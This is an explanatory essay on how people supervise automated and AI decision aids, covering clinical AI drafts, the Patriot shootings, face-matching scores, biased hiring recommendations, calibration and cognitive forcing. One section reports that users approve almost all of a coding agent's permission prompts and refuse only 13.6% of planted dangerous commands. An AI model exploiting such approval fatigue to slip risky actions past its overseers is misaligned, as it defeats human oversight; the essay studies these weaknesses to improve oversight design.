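A draft sets more by default than a preselected button because it fills in the whole answer. Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a clinician can send, edit or discard. To disagree with one bad sentence, the clinician has to notice it among several good ones.

Good writing may make AI drafts harder to disagree with. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small study of 20 messages in which health professionals rated GPT's replies above doctors' for empathy and readability, but the replies did not differ significantly in accuracy. A reader who assumes that a well-written draft was carefully prepared will give it more credit than it deserves.

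*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in live pilots clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent.

A high editing rate does not necessarily mean that clinicians are catching mistakes, since a doctor who shortens the greeting but leaves a wrong dose in place has still edited the draft. A hospital can test whether they catch mistakes by planting known errors in drafts, in a simulation that reaches no patients, and counting how many remain in the final messages. It also needs a comparison group that answers the same messages without drafts, because clinicians make errors of their own.

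The same test would suit a dispatcher whose system writes the message to the cockpit. The screen could fill in the flight number and the fuel on board from the airline's records, and leave her to enter the route and the reason for it.

### Acting on approval or acting unless stopped

Under management by consent, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person stops it. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied the supervision of automated systems, placed these at adjacent steps on a ten-step scale of automation. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the scale. At step five, the computer "executes that suggestion if the operator approves", and at step six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion.

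Requiring approval and allowing a veto differ most when the person doesn't respond. Suppose an AI recommends a route in each of 100 storms and is right 90 times. The dispatcher misses ten of the recommendations because she is on the telephone. One of those ten is wrong, so she sees nine wrong ones. Suppose also that she rejects six of those nine if the system needs her approval, but only four if she has to veto them.

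| Rule | Bad routes sent | Aircraft left on their old course |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 3 | 10 |
| Exception | 6 | 0 |

Requiring consent halves the number of bad routes but leaves ten aircraft heading for a storm. Whether it is safer to require consent or to act unless someone objects depends on how dangerous it is for nothing to happen. Waiting is safe when a system proposes deleting a patient's record, but not when it detects an incoming missile.

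People plausibly veto less often than they withhold approval, but this is uncertain. In the life-support experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people with a veto spent longer checking, perhaps because they had a fixed interval to fill. That result may not apply to someone who watches for hours. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even motivated operators struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it.

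### The Patriot shootings

The most cited case against management by exception is Patriot, a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board. In a 2004 paper on automation bias, Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automation, wrote that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, worked with confusing and often incorrect displays, and lacked training for such a complex system.

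Only the first of these concerns the default, and even there the short time limit is separate from the rule about what happens when it expires. Hawley and colleagues, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, attribute Patriot's attacks on friendly forces to track misclassification, meaning that the system wrongly identified objects on its radar. Requiring consent would not have corrected that, because an operator who had to press "approve" would have seen the same wrong label and had the same few seconds to doubt it.

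Training could have helped under either rule. Hawley and colleagues argue that supervising an automated system is a different job from operating one by hand and often needs more training, because the supervisor must know what correct behaviour looks like and gets little practice at taking over. A crew that knew how the system misidentified aircraft might have questioned a label before firing or before letting the system fire.

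The default could still have contributed. If an operator was unsure when time ran out, the missile would launch under a veto rule but not under a consent rule. Measuring that effect would require an experiment that gave similar crews the same radar tracks, labels and time limit, and changed only the rule. The shootings do not provide that comparison. Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode that leaves more of the work to the operator, so anyone who uses the case as evidence about vetoes needs to establish which mode each battery was in.

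There was also a real argument for automatic fire, because missiles arrive too fast for much deliberation and a crew who hold fire to be safe may be hit. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in its automatic mode in both Gulf wars. For friendly aircraft, however, the default should be to hold fire. Using one setting for both kinds of target makes the default depend on a classification that may be wrong. A safer design would let the system fire automatically only where friendly aircraft can't be, or only at tracks that no aircraft could produce.

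### Approval prompts for AI agents

Software agents apply management by consent to a very large number of small decisions. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the newsletter Resilient Cyber, *the human in the loop illusion* quoted Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

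An approval rate like that can't show whether people are checking. If ten of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a user who approves 97% rejects 30, which might include all ten dangerous commands or none of them. A reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99% and look more careless than that user. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable commands.

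Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They may well do so, since plans come up less often and are easier to judge. But a plan also gives users more to dislike, and they can reject a harmless one just to change a detail.

Tests with planted errors are more informative. In a study Anthropic paid for, 1,053 testers worked on programming tasks and at some point saw a prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. A separate automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

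The testers added very little protection beyond the classifier, which also blocked 137 of the 143 commands they refused. Counting their other six refusals would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This evidence comes from Anthropic and supports a change to its own product. The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own code. They knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful or convinced them that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands they refused, so readers can't calculate their sensitivity or decision threshold. If the people who met the command late in a session differed from those who met it early, some of the decline may not be due to fatigue. Even with these limitations, 13.6% is so low that the approval prompt is unlikely to be adequate as a main defence.

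In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, the agent acts unless a classifier blocks the action, and it returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This is management by exception, with software vetoing actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

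By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. Designers who ask for consent too often may lead users to turn the prompts off entirely. Users would be more likely to read each prompt if prompts appeared only for actions that are hard to undo, although the study didn't test that.

### What an override costs

The dispatcher's form can be analysed in the same way. Suppose that choosing the worse route costs the flight 20 minutes, whichever route it is, and that she counts her own time equally with the flight's. Switching from North to South takes her k minutes longer than accepting North. If p is the probability, in her judgement, that South is better, she gains by switching when

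20p > 20(1 − p) + k

which means that p must exceed 0.5 + k/40. With no extra work, she switches as soon as South seems more likely than not to be better. With a two-minute form she needs to be 55% sure, and with an eight-minute form 70%. Every case between 50% and 70% is one in which she thinks the system is wrong and follows it anyway.

Real dispatchers may be even more reluctant to override, because they have to spend time on the form while other people bear the delay. An override may also put a dispatcher's name on a list that a manager reads, whereas following a bad recommendation doesn't single her out. An airline that wants honest overrides should judge mistaken overrides and mistaken acceptances by the same standard.

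Only the difference in effort enters the formula, so equal work on both sides brings the threshold back to 50%. This suggests the following form for the dispatcher:

- No route starts out selected, and she can't press "send" until she has picked one.
- Each route takes the same number of clicks, including "none of these".
- If the airline wants a reason, it asks for one whichever route she picks, from the same short list (clearance, fuel, time, other).

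The last rule makes her give a reason even in the many cases where nothing is in doubt, and she may soon click the first item on the list without thinking. The airline could instead ask for a reason after a random tenth of decisions, showing the request only after she has chosen. The expected effort would still be the same for every route, but a tenth as much. Neither version is supported by the kind of evidence that exists for defaults, so an airline should try them before relying on them.

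The form also needs a rule for when the dispatcher doesn't answer. Sending North automatically after two minutes would be an even stronger default than preselecting its button, and doing nothing would leave the aircraft flying towards the storm. Under a better rule, the system would sound an alarm, pass the flight to a second dispatcher and, if nobody responds, start a holding plan that the airline and the crew agreed on before departure. That plan should keep the aircraft clear of the weather and leave enough fuel for any of the three routes. It is still a default, but it gives the dispatchers more time to choose a route.

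### When a default is right

Some defaults clearly help people. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention a study in which employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement savings scheme when their employer enrolled them automatically. Most presumably wanted to save, and anyone who didn't could leave later. Nobody was relying on the employees' decisions to join as a check on whether the scheme was sound.

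The dispatcher is there partly to catch the system's mistakes, and a preselected route makes her less likely to catch them. That is a good reason to leave the route blank even when the system is usually right. The fuel units, the map's starting position and the list of people copied on the message can start out filled in, because a wrong setting there is easy to see and takes seconds to change.

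## Showing scores, labels and reasons beside each option

A screen with no default, equal type and a shuffled order can still favour North if it prints "92" beside North and "61" beside South, because the scores restore the ranking that the layout removed. The scores may still be worth showing if they help the dispatcher decide how far to rely on the system in this particular storm. If they don't, they only show her which route came first. A label such as "recommended", or a sentence of reasons, can also either help her make that decision or only show her which route the system prefers.

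Much of the evidence comes from face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. Experimenters know the right answer, and people make many mistakes when the faces are unfamiliar.

### Scores that changed ratings but not choices

Facial recognition software gives police a candidate list, much as AFIS does for fingerprints, often with a score for each face. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 members of the public to act as examiners. Each saw a surveillance image of an armed robber beside three candidates, with "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. None of the candidates was the robber; all three were presumably innocent look-alikes whom the researchers had found online. Participants rated each candidate's resemblance to the robber from 1 to 7,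 then identified one as the robber or chose "none of them".

| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of the 110 identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants rated the man with a score of 98 as looking more like the robber, but they were no more likely to identify him as the robber. There were only 110 identifications, so his true share could be anywhere between about 26% and 43%, and the study could have missed a moderate effect. Dror and Wertheim's fingerprint experiments also found no main effect of the spread of scores on missed matches.

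Even the effect on the ratings may have arisen partly because the man with the highest score came first. The faces appeared in random order, but according to the method section the first, second and third candidates always had scores of 98, 90 and 84, so score and position seem to have changed together.

The abstract also reports that one kind of information led people to accuse the wrong man. This result comes from a second task, which used different faces and showed a line of biography instead of a score beside each one. The candidate whose biography mentioned convictions for similar crimes received 51.2% of the 84 identifications in that task. Its faces were all Black, while those in the score task were White, so the experiment can't show that biography sways people more than numbers do.

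Only 21 of the 149 participants passed the attention check, and Stewart and Kukucka kept the rest rather than change their exclusion rule afterwards. Inattention could have hidden an effect of the scores on identifications.

In the score task, 74% of participants accused an innocent man. There was no comparison group that saw no scores, so we can't tell how many of these errors the scores caused. But a score of 84 out of 100 sounds like a strong match. Participants learned that a higher score meant greater similarity, but that didn't tell them how often an innocent look-alike scores 84.

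### Labels that move the threshold

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested plain verdicts by giving 376 volunteers 12 pairs of faces on paper. They later excluded 33 volunteers for misjudging pairs of celebrities. One group saw no verdicts. For the others, each pair came with "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one, attributed to a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the verdicts contained no information about the faces.

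| | Labelled "same person" | Labelled "different people" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs judged the same | 72% | 66% |
| Non-matching pairs judged the same | 25% | 17% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Decision threshold (c) | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Here c measures how much resemblance people required before they called two faces the same. The labels clearly changed c, but the difference in d′ was small enough to be due to chance. Volunteers apparently told the faces apart about equally well with either label, but accepted a weaker resemblance when the label was "same person". In 100 non-matching pairs, that label would produce eight more false matches than the other label.

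The average rating moved by 0.39 of a step on the seven-point response scale, though the abstract describes the shift as a full step. Whether the verdict supposedly came from a computer or a person made no difference. Because each verdict had its own colour, green or orange, the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the colour.

In all three experiments in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) also found that accuracy fell when on-screen labels were wrong. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* that labels affected even people who were told to ignore them. An airline therefore can't rely on a note asking dispatchers to ignore the label until they have studied the routes.

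### Recommendations in hiring

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested the effect of showing AI recommendations beside job applicants. The final analysis included 528 participants. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men to interview. Two of the men were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four had similarly good résumés, and the fifth man was unqualified. Participants saw the first set of applicants without AI. In later sets, a simulated AI recommended some of the men, with varying degrees of racial bias.

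The table gives the estimated share of sets in which most of the men picked were White.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| One White man and one other | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards White men | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Only White men | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Only the other group | 9.3% | 13.8% |

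When the AI was moderately biased, it favoured one group in roughly three-quarters of cases, and people favoured that group at a rate not significantly different from the AI's. Some differences between moderate bias and no bias were not significant, particularly for low-status jobs. When the AI was severely biased, people resisted a little but still mostly followed it.

People picked three men, and the analysis dropped the sets in which they chose the unqualified applicant, so a White majority always meant two White men and one other. A 90.4% rate of White majorities therefore gives White applicants about 63% of the interviews, compared with half under equal treatment. That is still a large advantage for men who were no better qualified than the others.

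The task also made it easy to follow the AI's recommendations. The four good résumés were about equal, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation, and anyone who accepted both recommended men had already chosen a majority from one group. The experiment shows that labels can decide the choice between similar applicants, but not how often people would pass over a clearly better applicant because he had no label.

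A low opinion of the AI's recommendations gave people limited protection against their influence. When the AI recommended only candidates from the other group, the estimated chance of a White majority among those selected for high-status jobs still fell by about 45 percentage points, even among people who rated the recommendations as poor.

### Overruling a system that is usually right

People also reject correct labels. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) measured how well people matched faces, first on their own and then with a system's verdicts. In the first experiment, the system was right on 97.6% of pairs, and participants knew this. The 53 people who received its verdicts improved from 75.5% to 83.5% accuracy, still below the system's own accuracy. A control group without verdicts stayed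 at 75%.

Anyone who had copied the system's answers would have scored 97.6%. The system got two of the 84 pairs wrong, while the aided participants got about 14 wrong on average, so they overruled about a dozen correct answers each. They also became less accurate on the pairs the system got wrong, by about 5 points for matching faces and 15 for non-matching ones.

The verdicts helped on average, but people had no way of knowing which ones to doubt. Across five experiments, people aided by a highly accurate system were never as accurate as the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors even on pairs that people usually judged correctly without help. The experimenters created these errors by reversing some of the verdicts of real software, which had got every pair right.

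### Scores in place of verdicts

A similarity score might help people decide which verdicts to doubt, since the system is more likely to be wrong about a pair of faces that scores close to its cut-off. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave 54 people a score for each pair and 56 others only the label "match" or "mismatch". Of the 160 pairs, 16 were mismatches, to reflect how few travellers carry somebody else's passport.

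Both groups improved by about the same amount. People shown scores changed their confidence more the further the score was from the cut-off. People shown verdicts changed theirs by about the same amount for every pair, so they became relatively overconfident on the hardest ones. They were also more willing to call a pair a match, which makes it easier for an impostor to get through.

The threshold result is less certain than the confidence result. The two groups took part in separate experiments, one after the other, and the difference in threshold already appeared in the judgements people made on each pair just before seeing the system's answer. The groups may have differed from the start, or the answers to earlier pairs may have changed how people judged later ones. A third group of 111 people, who had no computer help, did not differ significantly from the group with verdicts. This suggests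 that rare mismatches make people tend to say "match" even without computer help, and that scores reduced this tendency.

These experiments can't show whether scores help people catch mistakes, because the system never made any. Kokje and colleagues used software that sometimes made mistakes and showed 75 people its verdicts with and without a similarity percentage. Adding the percentage raised accuracy by 1.13%, and the gain came from pairs the software had judged correctly. When the software was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage, but the difference wasn't significant. Carragher and Hancock had also added a similarity score to the verdict in one experiment and found no significant advantage.

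### What 90% has to mean

People can easily mistake a similarity score for a probability. The software that Kokje and colleagues used classed a pair as a match only if its similarity was at least 60%, so a pair marked "58% similar" counted as a mismatch. Mueller and colleagues rescaled their scores to put the cut-off at 0.5. In their set of faces, every pair above 0.5 was a match, so a reader who took a score of 0.6 as a 60% chance of a match would have been far too doubtful.

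A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, nine in ten of the recommendations marked 90% should be right. The airline can check this by grouping past storms by the stated confidence and counting how often the recommended route proved best in each group. A group of 100 storms gives a rough estimate. If the system was right in 90 of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%.

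The calibration check has to cover different kinds of storm. If the system is less reliable in fast-changing weather, showing its average accuracy of 90% beside every recommendation would look calibrated overall, but the figure would be too high in the storms when the dispatcher most needs an accurate one. Even if the system were equally accurate in all weather, a constant 90% couldn't help her decide which recommendations to double-check.

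Now suppose the system rules out South and gives North a 51% chance of being the best route and Coast 49%. In 100 such storms, she would be right about 51 times by always choosing North and 49 times by always choosing Coast. Almost any evidence of her own, such as a faint radar echo to the north, should outweigh that difference. A badge marked "best route" would make North look clearly better, and so would a bar chart whose axis starts at 48%, because North's bar would be three times as long as Coast's. The airline couldn't confirm the difference in practice, because estimating a rate near 50% to within one point takes about 9,600 storms.

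### When confidence changes what people should do

Calibrated confidence figures don't necessarily improve decisions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two plans for sending an uninhabited vehicle on a mission. An automated adviser recommended one plan and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right.

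Students who saw the confidence labels did no better overall than those who didn't. They used the labels, accepting more advice marked "highly confident" and rejecting more marked "somewhat confident", whether it was right or wrong. Their ability to tell good advice from bad did not differ significantly between the two confidence levels.

This is partly because, with only two plans, advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than the alternative. A student who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, while one who accepted only the "highly confident" advice and rejected the rest would have scored 65%. The label could improve decisions only by prompting students to check more carefully and find the errors. They took longer over the less confident advice, but the extra time wasn't enough to improve their decisions.

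The same article describes a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, who gave pilots confidence information from an aid for in-flight icing. The aid's advice was right 89% of the time at high confidence but only 25% at low confidence, so pilots could often gain by doing the opposite of low-confidence advice. Pilots who saw this information followed bad advice less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. Many of those with the information rejected all low-confidence advice, including the advice that was right.

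A designer should therefore decide what the dispatcher ought to do differently at each level of confidence. For example, the dispatcher might compare the forecast with the latest radar when confidence is below 70%. An overall accuracy figure in the corner of the screen may have little effect. Kokje and colleagues told 94 people that the same software was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, and found no significant difference in how well they performed.

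### Numbers, bands, ranges and unranked sets

| Format | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | North 51%, Coast 49% | Turns tiny differences into a ranking |
| Band | North and Coast both "40–60%" | Separates 59% from 61% |
| Range | Coast: 22 to 45 miles from the storm | Takes longer to read and compare |
| Unranked set | "North or Coast" | Hides the difference if the chances are really 70% and 30% |

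Numbers are suitable when the dispatcher has time to weigh them and the system has enough past cases to justify them. However, the uninhabited-vehicle article cites experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which a strength rating, odds such as 39:1 and a percentage all failed to improve how people used an aid.

Bands avoid false precision, although their boundaries are as arbitrary as those of colour bands. The evidence for them is mixed. Two bands gave no benefit in the vehicle experiment, but graded alarms such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high" worked better than two-level alarms in studies by Wiczorek and Manzey, cited in the same article. People in the alarm studies were also doing another task, and a quick signal of where to look may be more useful to someone that busy.

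A range can describe the outcome the dispatcher cares about. Coast's 35 miles of clearance is above the airline's minimum of 25, but a range of 22 to 45 shows that the aircraft might come closer than the minimum. The screen should state how often such ranges contain the true distance. It should also give a range for every route, because a route without one will look more certain than the others.

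An unranked set suits the near tie between North and Coast, because it rules out the poor route and leaves the close call to the dispatcher. The system could list enough routes for the set to contain the best one in, say, 95% of storms. If the set contains only one route, it is effectively a recommendation. None of these experiments tested ranges or unranked sets, so an airline would have to test them with its own dispatchers. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision, which changes when the scores appear but doesn't settle what format they should take.

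### Reasons that can be checked

"North is the fastest safe route" gives the dispatcher a reason to agree but nothing to check. She can compare "North assumes that the storm keeps moving south-east, from the 14:10 forecast" with the radar, and if the storm has turned north, she can see why the recommendation is wrong.

The vehicle experiment tested explanations of the second kind. In half of the missions, students saw only how much weight the adviser gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, they also saw its calculations, including the weather and other factors it had used. If the adviser had left out rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in its graph.

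With the fuller explanation, students accepted more correct advice, decided faster, and reported less work and more trust. Their overall sensitivity also improved, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the graph contained the error each time. Some correct recommendations also rested on harmless errors, so students had to find a mistake and judge whether it mattered, with 25 seconds for the whole decision.

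How people use the reasons may depend on whether they expect mistakes. In a 2023 study by Gegoff and colleagues, which the vehicle article summarises, fuller explanations helped people reject wrong advice from a system they knew to be less reliable. The explanations didn't help people catch a more reliable system's errors, perhaps because they no longer examined the details closely. A dispatcher whose system is right 95% of the time is in the same position as the people using the more reliable system.

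As Benk and Miller's results suggested, explanations can also make people more willing to agree without improving their judgment. Students in the vehicle experiment were more inclined to accept advice when they had the fuller explanation. If the airline added the explanation to help dispatchers catch mistakes, this effect would work against that purpose.

The most useful reason for the dispatcher may be a short line beside each route that gives the forecast it relies on, the forecast's time and any newer information the system left out. A line such as "latest radar image not used" points her to the window that shows the storm drifting north.

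## Choosing when to reveal the recommendation and how much checking to require

How the dispatcher interprets the recommendation depends partly on what she saw or did before it appeared. A line such as "latest radar image not used" helps her only if she is still open to changing her mind when she reads it. If North has been on her screen since the storm alert, she may already be looking for reasons to send it. If she has just chosen South herself, she may take the line as proof that she was right.

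### Anchoring and three sequences

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers who study advice measure how far it moves people with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the dispatcher estimates that North will clear the storm by 10 miles, the system says 20, and she settles on 15. The weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the system and 1 if she had adopted its figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. Moving halfway would generally be sensible if the advice is honest and independent of the person's own estimate. So moving towards advice isn't a bias in itself, and people can also move too little.

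| Sequence | What happens on the dispatcher's screen | Likely anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | North appears together with the storm alert | The system's route |
| Evidence first | She sees the radar, winds and fuel, and the system's choice appears later | Whichever route she has begun to favour, if any |
| Own answer first | She records a route, and then the system's choice appears | Her own route |

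If the recommendation appears first, she reads the radar with North already in mind, like the pilots who looked at a finished route on the national map and never zoomed in. Showing the evidence first gives her time to form a view, but she may spend that time on the telephone. Requiring her to record an answer before she sees the recommendation ensures that she commits to one, but it also gives her a position to defend. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that people who answer first then anchor on their own prediction when they interpret the system's output.

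### The first test of cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a snap judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from a second list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

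Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, in the forcing designs, had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The button and the wait are evidence-first designs. The table shows how people chose the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| Design | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
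| Forcing designs combined | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | not applicable | 49% |

The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice by a quarter, but people still did far worse than those who had never seen the advice. For the full decision, including the replacement, the share who followed the AI's wrong answer fell only from 30% to 26%, which wasn't a significant difference. The three designs also didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer recording an answer to a 30-second wait.

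Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when it was right, people agreed with it about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. In signal detection terms, people apparently became a little better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and more reluctant to accept either kind (c rose from about −0.5 to −0.2). These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, but they show why a gain of 19 points on wrong advice hardly affected the total. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a loss of about 5 points on good advice cancelled most of the gain.

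Participants found the forcing designs modestly less acceptable, rating them as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was significant. A 30-second wait matters more in a job than in an experiment. A dispatcher who waited that long for each of 40 reroutes in a shift would lose 20 minutes.

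Buçinca and her co-authors also compared the benefit for people who enjoy demanding mental work with the benefit for everyone else. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, where the increase was not statistically significant. When decisions were scored on the ingredient alone, both groups improved by a similar amount.

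Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a gentler method, giving people only part of an explanation so that they had to work out the rest. This reduced overreliance in its two studies, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. But *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions were more effective than no explanation and less effective than complete solutions.

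A complete solution may work better because it is easier to check. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants across them, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests that designers should first show the dispatcher the storm's latest position beside each route, before adding any compulsory pause.

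### Experts who kept their first answers

Most participants in these experiments were not experts in the task, but Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested 19 veterinary radiologists on 40 X-rays of dogs. The radiologists had to say which of 33 possible findings were present in each X-ray. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers, which they could then change.

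The radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07, one-sided test). In a later breakdown, the gap came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health (76% compared with 65%). For critical findings the gap was only two points, possibly because the radiologists looked harder when a mistake could kill the dog.

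Answering before seeing the AI's advice reduced the influence of both bad and good advice. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. The AI was more accurate overall than either group, so resisting its advice had little benefit on average.

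The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, about 5% of those that had disagreed with it. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they rated it as less useful. The two groups took about the same time, averaging 191 and 189 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied too much for a comparison of eight and eleven people to be conclusive.

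An employer who buys an AI system and then introduces this sequence may therefore get very little from the system. But people don't always keep their first answers. The physicians in the skin-disease experiment by Groh and colleagues also answered first, and they still changed many of their diagnoses in response to the AI.

### When the system fails completely

If answering first protects people from bad advice, it should help most when the advice is always wrong. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions* (2026), a randomised study in npj Digital Medicine summarised in Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), created that situation. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system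 had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the final block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The result suggests that recording an answer first is not a dependable safeguard.

It is much weaker evidence that answering first does harm. Neely gives no significance test or margin of error for the 13-point gap, and the groups were small, with 48 people in total. The researchers also deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and saw in the final block, so some of the errors may have come from confusing material rather than from the AI. The AI was always wrong in that block, so answering correctly meant rejecting its advice, which both groups did more than half the time. According to Neely, 38%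 of the participants were still in training, and the researchers call their evidence initial.

When asked whether the system had changed, most of the physicians hadn't noticed, or didn't say, that an aid they had been using had stopped working. That may matter more to an airline than the sequence. A dispatcher who handles one storm at a time will have trouble spotting such a decline. The airline can spot it more easily by tracking the system's results across all its dispatchers.

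### Unmasking the evidence in order

Forensic scientists have a stricter version of answering first, called linear sequential unmasking. It controls the order in which an examiner receives information, so that what she learns later can't quietly change how she saw the earlier evidence. Applied to a fingerprint search, it works like this:

1. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene on its own. She notes its features, whether it is good enough to compare, and how sure she is.
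2. She saves these notes in a form that she can't overwrite.
3. She sees the candidate prints without their ranks or scores, compares them with the mark and records a conclusion.
4. The laboratory reveals the system's ranks and scores.
5. She may now change her conclusion, but the original stays in the file, beside a note of what she changed and why.

The first step matters because a smudged mark can look like several different prints. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's print may find matching ridges in the smudge that she wouldn't otherwise have noticed. "Linear" means she works from the mark to the print and not back again. If she does return to the mark and sees a new feature, the file will show that she saw it only after looking at the print.

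The procedure also requires the laboratory to decide which facts the examiner needs. A suspect's confession is irrelevant to comparing ridges, so she doesn't need to know about it. A similarity score, however, contains information about the match. But if she relies on the score and a court then treats the score and her opinion as separate findings, the court counts the same evidence twice. Recording her conclusion before she sees the score lets others see what she concluded without it.

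For the dispatcher, the equivalent of the smudged mark is an ambiguous radar echo. Before she sees any route, she could note which way she thinks the storm is moving. The note would take a few seconds and would make it easier to tell later whether she had misread the weather or had read it correctly and then deferred to the system. But recording her first reading doesn't make it right. The veterinary radiologists also recorded their first readings, and they mostly stuck to them.

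### Time pressure and workload

People need time to think if they must answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of a deadline by having 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with it. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count harmful changes, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for a genetic test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert followed the AI from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one. In another 29, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

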